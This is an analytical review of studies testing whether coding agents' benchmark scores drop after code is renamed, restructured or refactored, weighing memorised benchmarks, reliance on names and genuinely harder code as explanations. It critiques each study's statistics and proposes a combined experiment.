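In one Django issue, the agent had to do more work to find the relevant code after the rewrite. Django automatically creates methods such as `get_color_display`, and the bug was that these overwrote a programmer's own method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder for database models and immediately found the two relevant files. In the transformed version, the method pattern was `render_%s_label` and the folder was also renamed. The agent listed directories, searched source files and tests, and built a small reproduction of the bug to confirm it had found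 the right place. It arrived at the same patch but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

Across all issues, exploration made up 81.6% of the additional actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues define exploration as moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they do. Editing and testing made up the rest. These shares fit the Django example, but agents also explore a lot on ordinary repositories, so part of the increase may come from agents taking more actions of every kind in their usual proportions.

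DeepSeek explored partly by running small pieces of code, which made up nearly a third of its extra actions, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched. Chen and colleagues argue that performance falls less for agents that explore more, since DeepSeek took the most actions of the three models they compare and had the smallest fall. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, because it took about as many actions as DeepSeek and had the largest fall of all, though on a less favourable set of issues.

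#### Questions about a repository

The team also tested 144 questions from SWE-QA, a benchmark where an agent explains how a repository works instead of changing it. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100. DeepSeek's barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but it needed 35 actions per question instead of 24. New names again caused most of the decline in scores.

### Why the two studies differ

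The most likely reason SchrodingerRepo found larger falls is that Mahmud and colleagues renamed only certain local variables. Classes, functions, files and folders kept their names, so an agent could still search for a class mentioned in the issue. Without the renaming level, the two studies roughly agree. SchrodingerRepo's reordering lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points and its code rewriting by 1.2 to 2.8, while the average falls for the groups in Mahmud and colleagues' study were between 1.3 and 3.7.

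The changes also differ in how much code they affect. New names appear in nearly every file an agent opens, while the random rewrites target about 7% of the lines. This difference can't fully explain which changes hurt performance, because the random rewrites always included the files that needed fixing.

The choice of issues probably widened the gap too. Mahmud and colleagues used issues that a strong model had already solved, and agents resolved most of them almost every time. The full benchmark has more issues that agents can only just solve, so a small obstacle is enough to make them fail. Gemini's 14.4-point fall was on issues chosen for signs of memorisation and shouldn't be read as typical. The effect of model strength is less clear. DeepSeek was the strongest of Chen and colleagues' models and lost the least, but Opus lost the most in the other study.

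SchrodingerRepo's translation layer, which replaces names as text passes between the agent and the real files, could cause additional failures. It translates a new name back only if that name has already appeared in the session. If an agent guesses a class name from the pattern of others, its search may find nothing even though the class exists. The layer also prevents an agent from recovering the original names from the commit history, because it would rename whatever the history shows.

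#### Changes aimed at the file to be fixed

Li and colleagues show that structural rewrites can also greatly reduce agents' performance. They too used SWE-bench Verified and mini-SWE-agent, but aimed three changes at the files that needed fixing. They routed every import through a chain of four extra files. They renamed the target file, put a folder with its old name in its place, and added fake files nearby that differed from it in small details. They also moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

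The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8% on the rewritten repositories, with losses between 12.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.6 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The agents opened 13 files on average instead of 5. In a harder set of tasks built from the same repositories, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 often kept exploring when they should have started editing. When asked to repair a broken link in an import chain, GPT-5 succeeded 11.1% of the time, and 81.9% after it received a summary of how the repository had been altered. The summary gave away much of the answer, but the improvement suggests that the repair itself wasn't what stopped the model.

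A programmer would also take longer to fix a bug in a repository full of detours and near-copies. The 17-point fall therefore mostly measures how well agents cope with a badly organised project, and is weak evidence about whether they rely on surface form.

#### Small programs

If agents use names mainly to find code, renaming should do little harm when there is little code to search. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Capture the Flags*, though for a different purpose. They ran 13 model configurations five times on each version of 16 small Python security puzzles, in which the agent has to recover a hidden text called a flag.

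Renaming every variable, function and class lowered the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.3%. Inserting useless loops lowered it to 88.5%, while useless conditions, functions or comments each left it at 94% or more. A mixture of all four insertions lowered it to 64.0%, even though the mixture added about as much code as a single kind. Adding renaming to the mixture lowered the rate further, to 55.7%, so renaming did more harm in cluttered programs, where the agent had to search, than in readable ones. Agents used search tools such as `grep` far more often on the cluttered versions, and their total tool calls nearly doubled.

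In 97.9% of the failures in this study, the agent used up its limit of 200,000 tokens rather than giving a wrong answer. This figure includes failures on versions that a separate tool had scrambled and compressed, which were much harder than the other rewrites. A larger token limit might have let some of the failed runs succeed.

### Java projects and commercial agents

Drăgoi's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (2026), found no loss in performance. It tested two widely used commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.1-codex, on 25 issues from two Java projects (24 for Codex). Each agent attempted each issue ten times on every version of the code. The first rewritten version had about 900 new names per issue, the next added changes to loops and conditions, and the last also shuffled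 the methods in each class.

| Agent | Original score | Renamed | Control flow changed too | Methods shuffled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.7 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Codex | 87.6 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so Drăgoi also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 2.5 points. For Claude Code, 19 of the 25 issues passed the equivalence test for every version, and for Codex 13 of 24 did. Results for the other issues were too noisy to decide. Codex's score on the same issue varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, far more than any effect of the rewrites. On one issue, ten runs with identical scores used between 1.7 and 19.1 million tokens.

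This result is weaker than it looks because the thesis scores each run by the percentage of tests it passes. Most of the issues have 100 to 400 tests, and a patch that compiles but doesn't fix the bug could still pass nearly all of them and score close to 100. So an agent could resolve noticeably fewer issues while its average score stayed within 2.5 points. The other repository studies count a patch that doesn't fix the bug as a failure.

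The rewrites were also mild. A language model chose new names close in meaning to the old ones, and the issue text used the new names too, so searching still worked. The renaming covered only files near the gold patch and left much of each project unchanged. Both agents tended to search and read about 14% to 16% more on the fully rewritten version, but most of these increases weren't significant.

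Drăgoi suggests that running code and tests protects agents from the losses seen in models that answer in a single step. That seems plausible, but the thesis includes no test of the agents without those tools. Its agents also used newer models than most of the single-step studies did, and the newer models may simply be better at reading code.

### Ordinary refactoring and the search for vulnerabilities

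Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, took their changes from real commits, while the studies above all use changes designed by researchers. They had a model describe about 2,000 C and C++ commits, grouped the descriptions, and kept the 21 most common kinds of change. These include moving repeated code into a shared function, replacing nested conditions with early returns, and adding locks around shared data. A coding agent then applied each change to other projects.

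The task comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws. An agent gets a codebase and has to produce an input that makes the program crash because of the flaw. Across six pairings of model and scaffold, agents succeeded in 32.8% of attempts on the original code and 20.4% on the rewritten code. The mean relative drop was 38.0% for changes to structure, 36.0% for changes meant to make code more robust, and 31.8% for changes meant to make it faster.

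Two neighbouring versions of the networking library Mongoose contain the same flaw and differ by one small refactoring, which moves two function calls into a helper in another file. GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in the earlier version. In the later one, it didn't connect the two pieces of code, followed a false lead and ran out of budget.

In 80% of the failed runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, though, the agent stopped with an input that didn't trigger the flaw, and running out of budget was the exception. Quadrupling the usual budget didn't restore the original success rate. The pattern was nearly the reverse in the security puzzles, where an agent could recognize a flag when it saw one. A search for an unknown flaw can go wrong much earlier.

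The size of a change had little to do with its effect. Replacing raw pointers with objects that manage their own memory altered a median of 368 lines and caused a mean relative drop of 62.7%. Adding new names alongside old ones altered 7,215 lines and caused a smaller drop.

Some changes improved some models' success rates. Adding locks raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 16.7% to 26.7% and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7% to 30.0%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.3% to 30.0%. Three other changes raised GLM-5.3's rate from 10.0% to between 13.3% and 16.7%. These gains may be due to chance. The paper describes a selection of 186 tasks, but nearly all its success rates for natural changes are consistent with about ten tasks run three times each. If that is the sample size, Sonnet gained three successes in 30 runs and Opus gained one.

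The rewrites may also have changed more than the form of the code. Zhu and colleagues ran each project's tests and confirmed that a known crashing input still caused a crash, which shows that the flaw was still there but not that it was as easy to trigger as before. Several of the changes, such as checking sizes before a memory operation or replacing fixed buffers with containers that can grow, are standard ways to prevent memory errors. They could have stopped other inputs from exposing the same flaw, making the agent's task itself harder.

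In a small test on four tasks, the team also applied some of the changes in reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 50.0% of runs on the original code. Moving repeated code into shared functions lowered this to 41.7%, and copying shared functions back into the places that use them lowered it to 8.3%. Three other pairs of opposite changes also lowered the success rate in both directions. This suggests that the published version itself had an advantage, because if one style were just harder to read, changing code from that style to the other should have helped. Part of the advantage could come from how the team chose the tasks, since they kept only those that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve in their published form. The model may also have seen that version in training.

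## Why pass rates fall: memorised benchmarks, lost names or harder code

If a model saw the published version of a task in training, a rewrite can take that advantage away without making the task any harder. That is one explanation for the falls in pass rate. Another is that the model relies on cues such as names, which would also help it on a task it had never seen. Or the variant may simply be harder to read, for people as well as models. The explanations predict different things:

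| Explanation | On tasks newer than the model | Most harmful rewrites | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the item | No fall | Those that make the item hardest to recognise | None |
| The model relies on names | A fall | Those that remove or falsify names | Smaller than on the model |
| The variant is harder | A fall | Those that add the most work | Similar to the model's |

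The three explanations overlap, and all of them can be true at once. The class name `QuerySet` may prompt a model to reproduce a memorised fix for one particular Django issue, or it may let the model draw on general knowledge of Django, as an experienced programmer would. Only the first is memorisation of a benchmark item. Removing names also makes code harder for people to understand, so a fall in pass rate after renaming could fit any of the three explanations.

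### What models remember of SWE-bench

Chen and colleagues tested models' memory of SWE-bench Verified separately from their SchrodingerRepo experiments. Human experts split each issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. They gave the model the issue's ID and a few pieces, but no code, patch or tests. They checked its answer for correct details that the prompt didn't contain or imply, then either revealed another piece or asked for something more concrete. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the issues, whether the name of an affected file, the logic of the fix, or part of the actual patch or tests. Every model recalled the patch or tests on more than 18%.

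The 18% is the stronger evidence. A model that knows Django can often guess which file an issue concerns, and a good programmer can work out the logic of many fixes from the bug's description. Running the same test on issues newer than the model would show how often such guesses succeed, but this experiment covered only SWE-bench Verified. The results also don't show whether pass rates fell further on issues a model remembered than on others.

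In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after the model's release. The issues came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new ones. The pass rate was 17.27% on both the original and the fully transformed repositories, whereas on SWE-bench Verified it had fallen by 11.2 points. The researchers conclude that SchrodingerRepo mainly removes familiar cues and doesn't make the tasks harder.

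That fits the memory explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 solved issues out of 110, from one model. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes. The same relative drop on these 110 issues would have left it with 14 or 15 solved, a fall of about 4 points. If the model lost five issues and gained five others, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −6 to +6 points. So the experiment can't rule out a relative fall as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

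The number of actions and the amount of text the model read are more informative, because they include failed runs as well as successful ones. The number of actions rose by 8% on the new issues, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified, and the amount of text read rose by 22%, compared with 255%. New names should make any repository harder to search, so the much smaller rises on the new issues suggest that the model's familiarity with the old repositories had been helping it navigate them. Chen and colleagues also saw larger increases in popular, long-standing projects. But a model can be familiar with a project without remembering a fix. The new issues were also much harder for the model, which could help explain the smaller rises, because an agent that is making no progress may take about as many steps whether or not the names have changed.

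### Contaminating a model on purpose

Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so some researchers have contaminated models on purpose. Guan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on CRUXEval for 20 passes through the data. This roughly tripled its pass@1 on the original benchmark, but made almost no difference on variants that combined switched loops, unfolded constants and random names. The result is a little surprising, because each variant keeps the original's input and output, and a model that had memorised those pairs could have ignored the program. The model's recall seems to have depended on the program's text as well.

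Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) ran a similar experiment on problem descriptions in *DyCodeEval*, which changes a problem's setting and keeps its algorithm. One original problem is to write a function that splits a string of words separated by commas or spaces. In the variant, the programmer works on a recommendation system and has to split a user's social media post into keywords. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes a setting, decides what each input stands for, and rewrites the description to match. It then checks that the new description agrees with the old one and with the reference solution.

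Researchers trained two small Llama models on leaked benchmark problems and compared them with copies of the same models that had not had this training. The table shows pass@3. For the variants, each program is a solution to a different version of the problem.

| Model | Original problems | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, contaminated | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
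| Llama 3.2 3B, contaminated | 88% | 24% |

The contaminated models gained 53 to 60 points on the original problems and lost 4 to 7 on the variants. So memorisation alone can cause a large fall in pass rate, and changing a problem's setting is enough to reveal it. Smaller changes may not reveal it. The overlap between HumanEval problems and their DyCodeEval variants was 0.17, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.82 after ReCode-style changes to individual words. A model could easily recognise a memorised problem after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so a steady score on such variants doesn't rule out memorisation.

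These experiments contaminated models heavily, whereas an ordinary model's training data may include a problem only a few times among billions of other documents. The models that were not deliberately contaminated also lost 4 to 5 points. The DyCodeEval paper acknowledges that some variants contain so much extra detail that they could confuse a reader, and about 5% of a manually checked sample were inconsistent with the original. A small fall in pass rate is therefore not evidence of contamination.

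A better sign of memorisation is a pass rate that falls much further than those of other models with similar scores. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stood out in this way on both HumanEval and MBPP. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, though a model trained on many similar exercises could stand out without having seen the benchmarks.

### Sudden drops as a sign of memory

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for memorisation without contaminating any models. They assumed that a memorised answer is lost suddenly as the prompt changes, while a skill fades gradually. For each task they made five increasingly altered versions, by paraphrasing descriptions or by giving more and more variables random names. If p(j) is the model's average performance at level *j*, with 0 for the original, the score is the largest drop between neighbouring levels:

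sensitivity = max over *j* of [p(j) − p(j+1)]

Suppose one model's performance goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and another's goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.5, 0.35, 0.2. Both end at 0.2, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.6 and the second 0.15.

The study covered eight open models and 19 benchmarks. On APPS, a large set of programming problems, StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-generation benchmarks. StarCoder's training data is known to include APPS, so the method seems to have found a real case of memorisation. But according to the paper, the training data also includes CodeContest, another benchmark in the study, and StarCoder's sensitivity there was much lower, so if the method detects memorisation, it missed this case.

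Two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of contamination had low sensitivity. Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes, scored below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues think this suggests that the models had learned general skills from such code, but they also offer another explanation. A model that has seen many copies of an item may recognise it even when it has been changed considerably, so renaming variables may not be enough to hide it.

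High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since Djiré and colleagues say it can come from memorisation or a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that fails every version of a task has a sensitivity of zero. The measure is therefore useful for choosing which benchmarks to investigate, but it can't show whether a model has memorised one.

### Keeping the surface and changing the task

The opposite test changes what a task requires and keeps its surface as similar as possible. A model that relies on a remembered solution should then give the old answer to the new question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution and adjust the description to match. For an MBPP task about binary numbers, the two solutions are:

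```python
def decimal_to_binary(n):         # original: 8 gives "1000"
    return bin(n).replace("0b", "")

def decimal_to_binary_rev(n):     # changed: 8 gives "0001"
    return bin(n)[2:][::-1]
```

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original and failed the changed version, which only asks for the digits in reverse order.

Their Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) combines two quantities. For each changed task, they compare the model's program with the *original* solution, once as syntax trees and once as text, and average the two similarities. *Sim* is the mean over all the tasks. The other quantity is the relative drop in pass@1, or zero if the score rises:

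HMI = Sim × max(0, 1 − pass@1 on changed tasks / pass@1 on originals)

The HMI is high only if a model does worse on the changed tasks and its programs still resemble the old solutions. For Llama 3.1 8B on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of harder tasks that use many libraries, the similarity was 0.213 and the relative drop was 0.444, so the HMI was 0.095.

Zhang and colleagues also reworded the original descriptions without changing the tasks, to check whether GPT-5's style was causing the failures. MBPP+ is MBPP with more tests. These are the pass@1 scores for two of their models:

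| Model and benchmark | Original | Reworded | Logic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BigCodeBench | 38.0% | 34.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, BigCodeBench | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

Rewording the descriptions alone lowered pass rates only a little, so these models didn't depend on the exact text. Changing the logic lowered pass rates far more on BigCodeBench. Four experienced programmers compared each changed task with its original and rated the changed task as similar in difficulty in 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs, harder in 11% and easier in 10%. Extra difficulty is therefore unlikely to have caused the larger drop.

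The tests could still explain part of the fall. For MBPP+, the team kept the original test inputs and computed new expected outputs. For BigCodeBench, it had to build new tests for the changed tasks, and any that were faulty or too strict would lower the score. The reworded tasks used as a control kept their original tests, so results on them wouldn't reveal faults in the new ones.

Similarity to the old solution is also weak evidence of memorisation, because only one piece of logic has changed. The two correct solutions above already look alike, so a failed attempt to solve the new task without recalling the old solution would probably still resemble it. Running each wrong program on the original tests would give better evidence, because a program that passed them would have solved the old task.

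Zhang and colleagues warn that a high HMI doesn't prove that a task was in the training data. In one of their experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on reference solutions from part of BigCodeBench, and its HMI on the remaining tasks rose from 0.072 to 0.182. The training had apparently made the model rely more on familiar solution patterns in general. A second copy, trained with rewards for passing tests, reached only 0.080.

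### How much harder the code becomes

Unfolding a constant, such as writing `5` as `7 - 2`, gives the reader a subtraction to do, and dead code adds lines that the reader must examine and dismiss. Guan and colleagues measured how much of the original text each variant kept, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. On CRUXEval, unfolding constants left an overlap of 70, and renaming variables left 41 to 43. If models failed mainly because they no longer recognised the text, renaming should have done more damage, but it lowered the average score by 4 to 5 points, while unfolding constants lowered it by 16. The two scores cover different sets of programs, but the gap is large and points to added work rather than lost memory as the main cause.

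In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) use their tool, GeneBench, to deliberately make code harder. It applies 22 kinds of rewrite to Python programs and uses a genetic algorithm to select variants that are more complex but still reasonably readable. One short CRUXEval function, which removes a prefix and capitalises a letter, gains a decorator, a thread, a second file and two calls to statistics libraries whose results are never used. The average CRUXEval program grows from 49 tokens to 304.

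GeneBench keeps a variant only if it passes the original's tests. Many of the rewrites, such as renaming a variable or moving a calculation into a function, preserve behavior if the tool applies them carefully. Others need guards that are easy to miss:

| Rewrite | How it can change behavior |
|---|---|
| Move a calculation into a thread | If the calculation raises an error, the main program can wait forever for its result |
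| Turn a loop into recursion | By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls |
| Replace built-in arithmetic with NumPy | NumPy's usual integers overflow, and Python's don't |
| Replace `a += b` with `a = a + b` | If `a` is a list, the first form also changes it for any other code that shares it |
| Add `try`/`except` | The handler may hide an error that the original would have raised |
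| Open an HTTP connection | The program now contacts another computer, which is an external effect and can fail |

The tests run more than 93% of the lines in the variants, but they could still miss changes like these, which could mislead a model that has to translate or repair the program.

The relative drops in the success rate were large for most of the 13 models but much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning models:

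| Task | Average of 13 models | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an input | 14.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Predicting an output | 23.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Translating to Java | 60.5% | 18.8% | 20.9% |
| Repairing HumanEval programs | 35.8% | 3.9% | 23.6% |
| Repairing ClassEval programs | 41.5% | 6.3% | 22.2% |

Pass rates fell most on translation, where the rewrites also add the most real difficulty. Java has no direct equivalent of a Python decorator or a scikit-learn call, so the model has to find a substitute or detect that the call does nothing.

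The GeneBench paper attributes the failures to complexity. Programs that models solved before rewriting but failed afterwards had gone through 12.8 rewrites on average, compared with 10.7 for all programs, and they scored higher on measures such as nesting and the number of branches. But each rewrite also makes a program look less like its published version, so memorisation would produce the same pattern. A better argument against memorisation is that single rewrites changed almost no results. Two models still showed relative drops of 4.7% to 30.3% after training on 106,000 other variants, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole cause either.

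### The same rewrites read by people

Comparing models with people is a more direct way to test whether a variant is harder for any reader. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues used results from an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. They gave the same functions to seven small models under a range of prompts. "Flattened" code splits a function into blocks inside a loop, with a variable that determines which block runs next. The table gives accuracy in percent:

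| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |

Flattening lowered accuracy by 6 points for the students and about 7 for the two strongest models, as one would expect if it makes code harder for everyone. Misleading names lowered accuracy by only 2 points for the students but by 11 to 12 for the same two models, so these models seem to rely on names more than people do. Meaningless names barely affected accuracy for either group, but the students took noticeably longer to answer. Accuracy alone can therefore miss an increase in difficulty, much as an agent's pass rate can hold steady while its costs rise.

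The most experienced students scored 55.6% on code with misleading names, compared with 40.5% on the original code. Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely on structure and pay less attention to names. Judging from the published percentages, there were only 27 answers in the misleading condition, 15 of them correct, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Le and colleagues also compared the accuracy of students and models on each version of each function. The correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the three others. This suggests that reasoning models and people have trouble with some of the same things. But some functions are hard even before they are rewritten, and that alone could produce a correlation. Correlating the *falls* in accuracy would show more directly whether rewriting lowers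 students' and models' accuracy on the same functions.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Existing experiments usually vary either the age of the tasks or the kind of rewrite. Separating the explanations requires varying both and measuring difficulty independently of the models. Researchers could collect tasks from before and after a model's training, chosen so that the model has about the same pass rate on both sets before any rewriting. They could then make three variants of each task. The first would look different but take people no longer to read, for example because its new names are just as informative. The second would have meaningless names. The third would keep its original names but have a more complicated structure, adjusted until people found it as hard as the second.

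Suppose the pass rate then fell by these numbers of percentage points:

| Variant | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different but no harder for people | 6 | 0 |
| Meaningless names | 13 | 7 |
| More complicated structure | 10 | 4 |

Every variant lowers the pass rate by 6 points more on the old tasks than on the new ones, which would be the effect of memory. On the new tasks, the more complicated structure lowers the pass rate by 4 points, the effect of harder code. Meaningless names lower it by 3 points more than the complicated structure does. People find the two variants equally hard, so those 3 points would measure how much more the model depends on names than people do. Real effects might not simply add together. For example, a model may use names mainly to recognise tasks it has seen, in which case renaming would lower the pass rate mostly on the old tasks.

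The experiment would need about 870 old tasks and 870 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between the columns, assuming that one task in five changed its result between original and variant and that the model attempted each version once. Repeated runs would reduce that number, but 110 new issues with a pass rate of 17% are far too few.
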